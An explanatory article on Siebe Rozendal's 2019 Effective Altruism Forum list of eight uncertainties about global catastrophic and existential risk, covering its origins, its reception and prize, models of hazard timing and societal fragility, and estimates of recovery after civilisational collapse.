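# Siebe Rozendal's eight uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk (2019)

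## The post, its background and its reception

Existential risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and superintelligent AI are the usual candidates. Money and researchers are scarce, so people in the field have to decide which risks to work on first. Siebe Rozendal's *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk* is a short list of broad matters on which, in Rozendal's view, too little was known to make that decision well. It appeared on 28 November 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

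### Terms

Rozendal uses *hazard* for an event that could lead to bad outcomes, such as a nuclear war, and *risk* for the probability of a hazard multiplied by its negative consequences. By this definition, a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths and a 0.1 per cent chance of 100 million deaths are equal risks. Rozendal does not follow the definition strictly, since the post also mentions a supposed 10 per cent risk of climate catastrophe by 2050, where the figure is plainly just a probability.

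A hazard can cause *global disruption*, which is severe damage to global systems that stops short of collapse. *Global collapse* is the loss of critical infrastructure and of more than half the world's population, which in 2019 would have meant nearly four billion deaths. A war that killed two billion people would therefore count only as disruption. *Recovery* is a return to roughly today's technological level after a collapse, and it may not happen. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

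The last of these terms is hard to define. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis finished four weeks before the post, compared two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition requires that intelligent life permanently fail to realise its potential. Rozendal objected that this leaves out a stable, technologically advanced dictatorship from which humanity has a tiny chance of escaping. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord instead count any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Their definition covers the dictatorship, but it oddly implies that extinction is an existential catastrophe only if the future would otherwise have been good.

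*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In the thesis, Rozendal describes a stronger version, on which it should be humanity's primary concern, and gives the arithmetic behind it. If the universe stays habitable for 100 trillion years, and the population stays at seven billion with lifespans of a century, there will be 7 × 10²¹ human lives. Most of those lives could still happen after a collapse followed by recovery, but none could after extinction. This is why longtermists distinguish sharply between the two, and why several of the eight items concern what happens in one case or the other.

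### The list

1. **Timelines:** when the various hazards are likely to strike, and in what order.
2. **Probability of recovery:** how likely humanity is to rebuild after a global collapse.
3. **Quality of recovery:** whether the rebuilt civilisation would do better or worse than the present one.
4. **Fragility of society:** whether only extreme events could bring down the global system, or lesser ones would do.
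5. **Long-term effects of disruption:** how far a catastrophe short of collapse would change humanity's course.
6. **Expected value of the future:** whether a future without extinction would be good.
7. **Civilisational invulnerability:** how to reach a lasting condition in which existential risk is very low.
8. **Other models and meta-uncertainty:** what the usual way of modelling the risk leaves out, and what else people ought to be unsure about.

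The eight uncertainties are in no particular order, although Rozendal thought some might matter orders of magnitude more than others. They were the ones that happened to be on Rozendal's mind, and not necessarily the most important. The post ends by inviting readers to add their own.

### Where the list came from

Earlier in 2019 Rozendal had worked for a time as a research assistant for Convergence Analysis, a new organisation that studies strategies for reducing existential risk. *A case for strategy research*, which Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote there, describes four steps for achieving a goal. Values research determines what to aim at, such as the lowest possible existential risk. Strategy research, defined as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", looks for a plan. Tactics research works out how to carry out one part of the plan, such as easing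 competition over human-level AI by fostering trust between the American and Chinese governments. The fourth step is action. They argue that people who skip strategy research still follow an implicit strategy, which in a young field is often wrong. Their example is the habit of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important.

Their case for more strategy research assumes that the value each level of research yields over time follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, because nobody has sorted out the questions. It speeds up as each good answer suggests new questions, then slows again once researchers have either solved the big ones or found them hopeless. They concluded that new effort should go to the highest level at which new information still makes a large difference, and for existential risk they judged this to be strategy. The curve is a conjecture that they did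 not fit to data, but they did name questions whose answers would change priorities, such as how likely civilisation is to recover after a collapse. They also urged researchers to publish their strategic views in blog posts before these met academic standards. Rozendal more or less did this in November.

Rozendal and colleagues admitted that such work could do harm. It might uncover new ways to cause a catastrophe, or waste money. As with any list of uncertainties, it might also overstate how uncertain everything is, so that careful people hold back while careless ones take the lead.

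Max, a commenter on the article, was more doubtful. Max thought there were probably many undiscovered considerations large enough to overturn existing priorities, but that this type of research had nearly exhausted the ones it could reliably find. Max added that Convergence could prove this wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. Max was also pessimistic about outside researchers doing desk research on how to divide resources among existential risks. Rozendal replied that this was almost exactly the next project.

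That project took Rozendal to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge from July to September 2019. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research on these risks, sponsored the visit. CSER was running its first internship scheme, with four summer visitors. Rozendal worked with the philosopher Simon Beard on whether extinction risks or collapse risks deserve more attention. According to CSER's profile page, *Siebe Rozendal*, the aim was a high-level model for comparing extinction risks with one another. Most of the post's list covers things a modeller would need to know before building such a model, and Rozendal links to a separate write-up for the technical description of how these models work.

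Beard was also second supervisor of the Groningen thesis, dated 31 October 2019. In it, Rozendal asks whether reducing the risk of human extinction is valuable at all, and answers that this depends partly on one's moral views and partly on how much likelier a catastrophe is to disrupt civilisation than to end it. The thesis includes arguments that disruption would harm the long-term future and that there is little to gain by postponing extinction just to keep the choice open. Both arguments reappear in the post in a sentence or two. The thesis closes with suggestions for further research that read like an early version of the post's list: how likely recovery is, how it would turn out, how the chances of disruption, collapse and extinction compare, and what global catastrophes do to the societies that survive them.

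Rozendal later criticised the thesis in an author's note, published under the same title by Effective Thesis, an organisation that advises students on research topics. The note said that the thesis's empirical arguments were not so strong, even though they decide the conclusion. By then Rozendal had also come to think that the case for reducing extinction risk depends less on how good the future will be and more on how the work itself changes humanity's course. Rozendal was therefore already giving the fifth item on the list more weight and the sixth less.

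The link with Convergence continued after the post. *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020), which Rozendal wrote with three others, divides strategy research into mapping the space of possible actions and consequences, constructing strategies, modelling their effects, and choosing between them. The eight uncertainties belong mostly to the mapping. The researcher Michael Aird, who posted as MichaelA, added in a comment that it is quite easy to map part of a space and then overestimate how much of it one has covered.

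### Score and prize

The post has 85 points from readers' votes on the Forum, which ties it with one other post for eleventh place in the November 2019 archive. The top post, Ben Kuhn's guide to starting a for-profit company in emerging markets, has 154. Rozendal's post has nine comments, of which five make substantive points and the rest are replies and a notice that the post had won a prize.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the EA Forum and its monthly prize, gave Rozendal third place and $250. Kuhn's guide took first place and $750, and Tyler John's list of institutions for future generations took second and $500. Gertler (2020) announced the awards in *EA Forum Prize* on 16 January 2020.

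The four judges that month were Aaron Gertler, a Forum moderator; Peter Hurford and Rob Wiblin, who were among the highest-scoring users when the site relaunched; and Larks, a regular contributor. Each had ten votes, plus any left over from the previous month's ten, and could give up to three to a single post, so a post could receive at most twelve. Nearly everything posted in November was eligible, except procedural notices, bare links and posts with scores of zero or below. Judges could not vote for their own or their colleagues' posts, but otherwise used their own criteria. The announcement does not include vote counts.

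Of the four judges, only Gertler's reasons are known. Gertler wrote that open questions drive new academic research and can help academics enter a field. Rozendal's list was "not quite a set of open questions", Gertler wrote, but someone could use it to produce one, and its citations would show newcomers where to start reading. Gertler praised the list's usefulness but did not judge whether Rozendal's claims are right.

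Gertler also disclosed having looked over the draft at Rozendal's request, making a few minor comments but contributing none of the content. However, under the seventh item, Rozendal credits Gertler with suggesting a line of research on the trade-off between reducing existential risk and improving the quality of the future. The suggestion takes up one sentence, and Gertler may well have considered it a minor comment, but it means that a judge supplied one of the ideas in a post that the judges then rewarded.

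### Later use

There is little sign that the post started any research, if that was its aim. Searches have found no scholarly work that cites it. In a report written in February 2020, CSER listed it among the results of the summer visits and called it useful, though the host institution could be expected to say so. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography includes the post and uses its opening paragraph as the abstract.

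A more interesting candidate is *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), a much larger collection that Aird wrote for Convergence Analysis. Seven of Rozendal's eight items have a close counterpart in it. Aird asks how existential risk will change over time, how resilient society is, how likely recovery from collapse is, and whether humanity can achieve "existential security", Ord's term for something close to invulnerability. Aird also considers the quality of recovery, including the possibility of a "scarred" recovery that restores technology and wealth but leaves the long-term outlook worse. The eighth item has no close match, though Aird asks about risks that nobody has yet noticed.

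Aird thanks Rozendal for comments on an earlier draft, but the post does not appear in Aird's text, so the overlap between the two lists does not show that one grew out of the other. Convergence Analysis names the ideas and earlier writings of Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson as the source. Both were Rozendal's co-authors on strategy research, so the overlap may go back to conversations they all had before either list existed.

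Aird also kept a directory of research-question collections, last updated in December 2022. Rozendal's post is not among the seventeen entries in its section on longtermism and catastrophic risk. The omission is a little surprising, because Aird was willing to include pieces that were not written as lists of questions if a reader could easily infer questions from them, and Gertler described the post in almost the same way.

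Inclusion in the directory might not have helped much. Looking back, Aird knew of no one who had definitely used it to choose a research project and then finished that project. The directory had strongly influenced two other well-received collections, one of them from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but Aird saw no clear signs of impact from those either. A commenter who kept a collection of small research projects reported similar results. Nobody had written to take one on, and going through the collection in person with interested newcomers had very limited success.

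That commenter offered two explanations. Even a small contribution to research is slow and intimidating to make, and people find it hard to work alone on someone else's problem when they have their own interests and sense of what matters. Recognition, useful skills or a collaborator might make up for this. Aird suspected that pay and an organisation to work in would help most people, but did not think that curious people with some free time strictly needed them, so remained puzzled.

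None of this is a measurement. People who take an idea from a list seldom tell its compiler, and one reader told Aird that they returned to the directory from time to time to decide what to research next. Still, Aird was well placed to hear of successes and had expected some. Their absence led Aird to drop a plan for a central, editable database of research questions and turn to training programmes, mentorship and the growth of research organisations.

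## How to model the risk: timing, fragility and alternative models

Three of Rozendal's eight uncertainties concern how to estimate existential risk: when hazards are likely to occur, how fragile society is, and whether to start from a list of hazards.

### Timing

Researchers often state existential risk as a percentage over a fixed period, such as the next hundred years, assuming that no other catastrophe comes first. Rozendal points out that the risk is probably uneven over that period. The danger from climate change, for instance, grows as temperatures rise. Anyone comparing a near hazard with a distant one therefore has to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive long enough to face the distant one.

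Suppose that hazards come one after another. Let p₁ be the probability that the first causes an existential catastrophe, p₂ the probability that the second does so if the first has not, and so on. The probability that the catastrophe comes from the kth hazard is then

pₖ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ₋₁)

Even a 10 per cent chance that climate change causes a global catastrophe before 2050 would lower the risk from AI after 2050 by only a tenth, for example from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. This counts against an argument Rozendal had often heard from people outside effective altruism, that nobody should worry about futuristic risks such as AI because climate catastrophe is so likely in the near term.

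One commenter on the post used a more extreme example, with a 90 per cent chance of a biological catastrophe before 2030 and, if that does not happen, a 90 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. The total risk is 99 per cent, of which AI contributes only 9 percentage points (0.9 × 0.1). The commenter concluded that earlier risks "overshadow" later ones. Both this example and Rozendal's discount the later risk by the probability of the earlier catastrophe, which is 90 per cent here and 10 per cent in Rozendal's.

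In the commenter's example, however, eliminating either the biological risk or the AI risk would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The chance of surviving both is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), and the order of the factors makes no difference. The 9 points therefore don't measure how much AI matters. The discount reflects which hazard is likely to strike first, and that is a poor guide to which one to work on. Timing still matters for other reasons, since a later catastrophe allows more people to live first and leaves more time to prepare.

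The discount also applies in full only if the earlier catastrophe prevents the later hazard permanently. Extinction would, but a climate catastrophe with billions of survivors might only delay advanced AI by some decades. If such a catastrophe had a one in ten chance of preventing AI permanently, Rozendal's discount would shrink from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. An earlier catastrophe could even make a later hazard worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) observes in *Extinction of the human species* that a planet damaged by nuclear war might lack the resources to divert an asteroid.

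Rozendal adds a second discount, for the chance that civilisation becomes invulnerable before the later hazard arrives. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence will arrive before 2100 should heavily discount any existential risk after 2100. Rozendal does not explain why, but presumably a superintelligence would either destroy humanity or give it the means to protect itself, leaving little of the later risk.

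Forecasters now expect that date to come much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, and infer from it that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

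If superintelligence follows soon after, Rozendal's second discount would begin around the end of this decade instead of in 2100, and it would apply to most of the risk from slow hazards such as climate change. The first discount would almost vanish, because a 10 per cent climate risk spread evenly from 2019 to 2050 comes to about 0.3 percentage points a year, which leaves little chance of a climate catastrophe before AI. But Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so the later risks may shrink because AI has already done the damage. If superintelligence arrives but leaves the world no safer from war or engineered disease, the second discount does not apply.

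### The multi-hazard model

Rozendal thought that most effective altruists estimated existential risk with what the post calls a multi-hazard model. They take nuclear war, pandemics, superintelligence and extreme climate change in turn, and ask how likely each is and how likely it then is to cause collapse or extinction. For a hazard h, the contribution to existential risk is

P(h) × [P(extinction | h) + P(collapse | h) × P(no recovery | collapse, h)]

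where the vertical bar means "given". The last term is there because a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers. Take an invented example in which a nuclear war has a 20 per cent chance of happening, a 1 per cent chance of then causing extinction and a 10 per cent chance of causing a collapse, from which humanity fails to recover one time in ten. The contribution is 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.4 per cent. If the hazards are independent and the contributions small, their sum is roughly the total risk. The formula leaves out permanent losses that involve neither extinction nor collapse, such as an inescapable dictatorship.

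The first term, the chance of the event, is easily confused with the whole product. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of a volcanic existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, call such figures wild underestimates and cite a figure of 1 in 6 from a paper that Mani co-wrote. But the 1 in 6 is the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation, while Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Both figures could be right if about one such eruption in 1,700 had that result.

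The conditional terms are the hardest to estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study in which a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly through famine, and a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion. Only the second could be a collapse in Rozendal's sense. Another modelling team expects much less soot in the atmosphere and so a much milder outcome.

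### Fragility

Rozendal mainly objects that users of the multi-hazard model seem to assume the world is resilient, so that only extreme events can cause a collapse. Complex systems can look stable until they suddenly fail, as the financial system did in 2008. If society is fragile in this way, Rozendal argues, focusing on hazards is misguided and people should work on making the global system more resilient. If society is resilient, minor hazards hardly matter. Major hazards would still be the main source of collapse and extinction, but they would more often cause only disruption.

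The formula can also describe a fragile world, since a researcher can enter a high probability of collapse for a modest hazard. But the list of hazards would then have to be enormous, because any of thousands of ordinary shocks might start a collapse. Preventing one shock would achieve little if another would soon do the same damage. Strengthening the system would reduce the danger from all of them.

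The Covid-19 pandemic began within weeks of the post. Sundaram and Mani put the deaths at 7 million, or perhaps as many as 20 million. The pandemic disrupted work, travel and trade in most of the world, yet food supplies, power and government kept working in most places. This is evidence against extreme fragility, but it is much weaker evidence about how societies would handle a shock that kills a larger share of essential workers or destroys infrastructure.

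In a comment on the post, David Manheim linked to a more developed account of fragility, his preprint *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), later published in *Futures* as *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim presents this as an addition to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns inventions that would devastate civilisation by default. In Manheim's version, no single invention has to be dangerous, because harmless ones can accumulate into a system that nobody can keep running.

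Manheim starts with a system that needs all of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₙ)

If the system has ten parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, its chance of failure is nearly 10 per cent. With a hundred such parts, it is 63 per cent. Manheim's example is farming. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, and if the servers go down, the irrigation may stop too.

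This arithmetic makes some failure likely somewhere. A global collapse requires many systems to fail together, and Manheim names three further conditions. People must be unable to go back to simpler technology, for example because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired. Failures must be rare enough for very complex systems to develop between them. And failures must either spread from one system to the next or have a common cause. Carmakers discovered one such common cause in 2011, when the tsunami in Japan shut a single factory that made the pigments for all their suppliers' metallic paints.

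Manheim argues that companies will spend too little on preventing such failures, even though they have reasons to prevent them. A company can lose no more than its own existence, however much its failure damages everyone else, so resilience is a public good that markets undersupply. Moderate spending might even make the eventual failure larger, because if failures become rarer but still happen, systems have longer to become complex and interconnected.

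Manheim says that the hypothesis depends on assumptions, any of which could prove false. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep gaining efficiency at the expense of resilience. Economic growth must not create so much abundance that backups become cheap. Fragility must also remain hard to detect. Computer networks show that the first assumption is not inevitable, since engineers designed them to survive faults. Manheim answers that engineers plan for the faults they expect, whereas an ecosystem can withstand some that nobody expected because many species can fill each role.

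The mechanism is plausible, and each part of it has real examples, but no measurement shows that the world as a whole is becoming more fragile, or how fast. The speed matters because the hypothesis includes the word "indefinitely", and over unlimited time even a small constant risk of collapse adds up to near certainty. The hypothesis is therefore useful for setting priorities only if fragility is rising quickly enough to matter in the coming decades or centuries. Manheim thinks the risk in farming is probably not yet critical. The practical advice, which is modest and does not depend on collapse being inevitable, is to look for fragility, reduce it where this is cheap, and invest in technologies that make society more resilient.

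### Other ways to divide up the risk

Rozendal warns in his eighth item against relying on any single model, since each highlights only part of the problem. He mentions three alternatives.

The first is *agential risk*, a term Rozendal takes from a 2016 work by the philosopher Émile Torres for risk that comes from people's behaviour, whether intentional or not. A researcher using it asks who might cause a catastrophe and why, as well as what the catastrophe would be. For example, the same virus might be released accidentally by a careless laboratory or deliberately by a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and better safety training would help only with the laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to wipe out everyone except its own members, tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks. It failed in its larger aim, but ÓhÉigeartaigh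 notes that advances in biology are making biological weapons cheaper and easier to develop.

The second comes from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 article. They write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how the two come into contact. In a "boring apocalypse", humanity succumbs to slow or indirect processes that are not spectacular enough to appear on a list of existential hazards. They also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by origin. Some come from being human or living on Earth, some come from inaction or misguided action, and some are deliberate.

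The third model, from *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), divides each scenario into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. In their example, a large asteroid hits the Earth because people lack the technology to deflect it. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the planet and blocks enough sunlight to ruin the food supply.

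Liu and colleagues divide the same event differently. The asteroid is the hazard. Humanity is exposed because almost everyone lives on one planet, which nobody can change soon. Humanity is vulnerable because it depends on crops that need sunlight and has not developed enough other food. People could fix that lack of other food, since it results from inaction. A multi-hazard model, by contrast, represents the asteroid mainly as a small probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century, which is low enough that a researcher might reasonably end the analysis there.

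Avin and colleagues point out that supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could also block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so one investment in food that grows without sunlight would help with all three hazards. A researcher who assessed each hazard separately could undervalue it each time. Avin and colleagues add that usefulness against several hazards does not by itself make something a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probabilities still matter. Their classification can therefore help researchers choose what to look at, but it cannot replace the estimates in the multi-hazard model. Liu and colleagues' formula cannot replace them either, because it comes with no units for measuring vulnerability or exposure.

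Another commenter, Matt, suggested adding geography. A pandemic starts in one place and probably reaches well-connected regions first, while a nuclear winter affects some regions before others. Matt thought these patterns were completely unknown, but that knowing them would help people put protective measures where there would be time for them to work. Rozendal replied that this was close to Avin and colleagues' spread mechanisms and that some of it was already known. Nuclear winter would probably hit the northern hemisphere harder, because nearly all the targets are there. In an epidemic, a new case is much more worrying in a new country than in a place that already has the disease, which is why officials were then checking travellers at the borders of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

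The eighth item also covers *meta-uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what to be uncertain about. Rozendal's example is the list itself, which is bound to have left things out. Avin and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Researchers can combine critical systems with spread mechanisms to find combinations that nobody has studied, then ask whether any could be dangerous, though surprises would still be possible. Ord instead estimated a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen risks from human activity would cause an existential catastrophe this century. This includes them in the total risk, but there is very little evidence to base the number on.

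### Should researchers still go hazard by hazard?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise existential risk research for using "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment". They say these models are hard to justify and take the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. They see the models as part of a wider "techno-utopian approach", which also includes contested moral views such as strong longtermism. They worry that researchers who rely on this approach could recommend responses that do more harm than good.

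The best case for assessing individual hazards is that people have to choose between them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that people must put numbers on the risks to set priorities and to judge trade-offs, such as whether to develop a technology that would reduce one risk and increase another. Beard, who had worked with Rozendal in Cambridge, and the two co-authors reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They compared the methods behind the claims for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers.

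Beard and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. Two estimates of the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both used the same simple model. Researchers also kept citing poor estimates when better ones existed. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for consulting experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts make estimates, see the group's and then revise their own.

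A commenter on Rozendal's post had raised the more basic problem that an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can work out its probability from how often it has happened. Beard and colleagues describe two ways around this. Most researchers in the field treat a probability as a degree of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in. Others calculate it from the frequency of smaller or earlier events. One estimate of the risk of nuclear war, for example, multiplies the probabilities of four steps in a crisis. Past events may still mislead this second group, because nobody would be here to record a catastrophe that had wiped out humanity.

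This is a defence of using numbers more than of treating hazards in isolation. Beard and colleagues accept that global catastrophes usually have several causes, and they want assessments to consider how resilient global systems are. This is hard in practice because thirteen kinds of hazard make 78 possible pairs and 286 possible groups of three, and there is hardly any data on these combinations. Assessing one hazard at a time leaves out most of the interactions, but trying to include them all would mean guessing most of the time.

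Recent reviews show researchers using both approaches. Sundaram and Mani, writing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, describe a field that is moving towards the study of whole systems. For example, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, examines how hazards and vulnerabilities arise within the global system and amplify each other. Sundaram and Mani work at CSER, as do most of the researchers whose work they use as examples, so the shift may be less advanced elsewhere. They also cite a study that sorted the field's papers into ten clusters by shared references. Four of the clusters are each about a single hazard or technology, such as climate change or AI, and only one is about resilience and food. They add that governments and international bodies still mostly deal with one hazard or class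 of hazards at a time.

ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote the classification by Avin and colleagues and the paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues, but he organised the 2025 review of extinction risks by hazard, with a section on combined threats near the end. He concludes there that total extinction is "a very high bar", even for several threats together. If he is right, fragility affects the risk of collapse much more than the risk of immediate extinction, and its importance for the long-term future depends largely on whether the survivors could recover.

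## What follows a catastrophe that humanity survives

The case for focusing on emerging technologies, such as engineered viruses and advanced AI, depends largely on the expectation that survivors of a collapse would rebuild, since these technologies seem more likely than older hazards to leave no survivors. Rozendal thought there was too little research on recovery to justify confidence that survivors would rebuild.

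### Would survivors have enough time?

People who expect recovery mainly argue that humanity would have plenty of time. The Earth will remain habitable for another 100 million to a billion years, and natural hazards are unlikely to kill everyone for a long time, so even a very slow recovery would probably finish before anything ended it.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, put limits on the natural risk. They did not add up asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards, because this would miss the unknown ones. Instead they reasoned from how long humans have already lasted. If the risk of extinction is μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

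e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, since the chance at that level of risk would be one in ten. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and applying the same one-in-ten standard to it gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000.

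Nobody could have done this calculation if humanity had died out early, so the long record might be misleading. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. If the ability to study the past arises through a single chance event, the bias less than doubles the limits. The bias becomes severe only if observers able to study the past almost never appear early in a species' history, which the researchers found implausible. The limits also fit the fossil record, in which the typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years.

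The survivors' estimated chances depend greatly on which limit one uses. If they needed 10,000 years to rebuild, they would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long at an annual risk of 1 in 870,000, but only about an even chance at 1 in 14,000.

Humans spent nearly all of those 200,000 years without cities or industry, so the record mostly shows that they can live as hunter-gatherers for a very long time, rather than that they could rebuild. The limits also apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. This excludes leftover weapons, engineered diseases and human-caused climate change, any of which the survivors might face.

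Rozendal had further doubts because large societies need a climate suitable for farming, and nobody knew how much of the remaining time would provide one. People have also used up much of the most accessible fuel and ore. In the thesis, Rozendal credits Karim Jebari with the point that a second industrial revolution may need fossil fuels that are no longer available. In the post, Rozendal adds a rule of thumb from the researcher Luke Kemp that the later the collapse comes, the worse humanity's prospects are.

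The chance of recovery also depends on the type of collapse. A pandemic would leave machines, libraries and farmland intact but might kill almost everyone who knew how to run them. A nuclear war might leave more people alive, with less equipment and several years of failed harvests. Rozendal concluded that there is no single probability of recovery. One can still calculate an average, but it depends on how likely one thinks each type of collapse is.

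### Estimates of recovery

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez thought extinction within a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if half the world's population died but infrastructure survived. She still thought it "fairly unlikely" if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people with ruined infrastructure and a temporarily altered climate. She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

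One reason is that the survivors would live in many separate places. Suppose 8 million people remain in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, because a long global winter would hit many groups at once.

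Leftover supplies would also give people time to learn how to feed themselves. This may be hard, since several well-equipped European expeditions starved in places where local people lived well. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them already have the skills.

Rodriguez then estimated the chance of rebuilding in a draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later. The draft starts from a world where people have gone back to hunting and gathering. Farming would probably return quickly in a suitable climate, because several societies developed it independently after the last ice age. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because there has been only one industrial revolution, and historians disagree about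 whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to another.

Rodriguez guessed that industry would emerge about 10,000 years after farming, or 90,000 years after if Britain's industrial revolution had come unusually early by luck. She then divided both times by a number between 3 and 90, because survivors would have books, scrap metal and other remains to work with. This gave 100 to 3,700 years in her best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her pessimistic one.

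In her calculation, only natural extinction can prevent recovery. If extinction and recovery each have a constant chance of happening per year, the chance that recovery comes first is

E / (E + R)

where E is the average time to extinction and R the average time to recovery. Her figures roughly match this formula:

| Natural extinction risk per year | As slow as the first time (300,000 years) | Pessimistic case (1,000–33,000 years) | Best case (100–3,700 years) |
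|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 4.5% | 32–93% | 81–99% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 74% | 97–99.9% | 99.6–99.99% |

Rodriguez used the lower row for her main conclusion, that the chance of recovery is between 97 and 99.99 per cent. The weakest part of her estimate is the speed-up of 3 to 90 times, which comes from multiplying several guesses together. The largest guess is that surviving institutions and values would make recovery five to ten times faster, which she calls "very speculative". Without it, the other guesses give a range from about half the original speed to nine times that speed.

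Rodriguez's answer to the problem of lost knowledge is more convincing. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, even though Roman ones were still standing, but the Romans left nothing like today's millions of libraries. She counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Some coal would also remain easy to reach. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850.

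The percentages are still probably too high as estimates of a return to roughly today's technology. Rodriguez's timescales end with a new industrial revolution, and survivors would then have to get from steam engines to computers. They might also stagnate without going extinct, or destroy themselves with weapons on the way. Rodriguez warned that parts of the draft were likely to be substantially wrong. By the time she published it, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

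She was also less sure that there would be enough resources for many recoveries. Suppose that each civilisation that develops very dangerous technology either reaches lasting safety, with probability s, or collapses, with probability c, or dies out. If survivors of a collapse recover with probability r, and every new civilisation faces the same odds, the chance of eventually reaching safety is

s / (1 − c × r)

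With invented values of s = 0.5, c = 0.4 and r = 0.9, the chance is 78 per cent before a collapse and 70 per cent just after one. But later civilisations would probably face worse odds, because earlier ones would have used up more of the fuel and ore.

A calculator published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 lets users include this decline. With its creator's pessimistic inputs, humanity has a 38 per cent chance of eventually spreading to other stars, which falls to 22 per cent after a collapse to pre-industrial technology. By that measure, the collapse would be 44 per cent as bad as extinction. The creator's more optimistic inputs reduced that figure to 17 per cent. With inputs from David Denkenberger, who co-founded a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, it was 27 per cent. These inputs are personal guesses, but even the most optimistic set makes a deep collapse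 a serious loss for the long-term future.

A commenter on Rozendal's post linked to two small polls on the total harm that catastrophes would do to the long-term future. One went to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes, and seven replied, including the person who ran the poll. On average, they expected a full-scale nuclear war to reduce humanity's long-term potential by 17 per cent, and a 10 per cent fall in food production to reduce it by 5 per cent.

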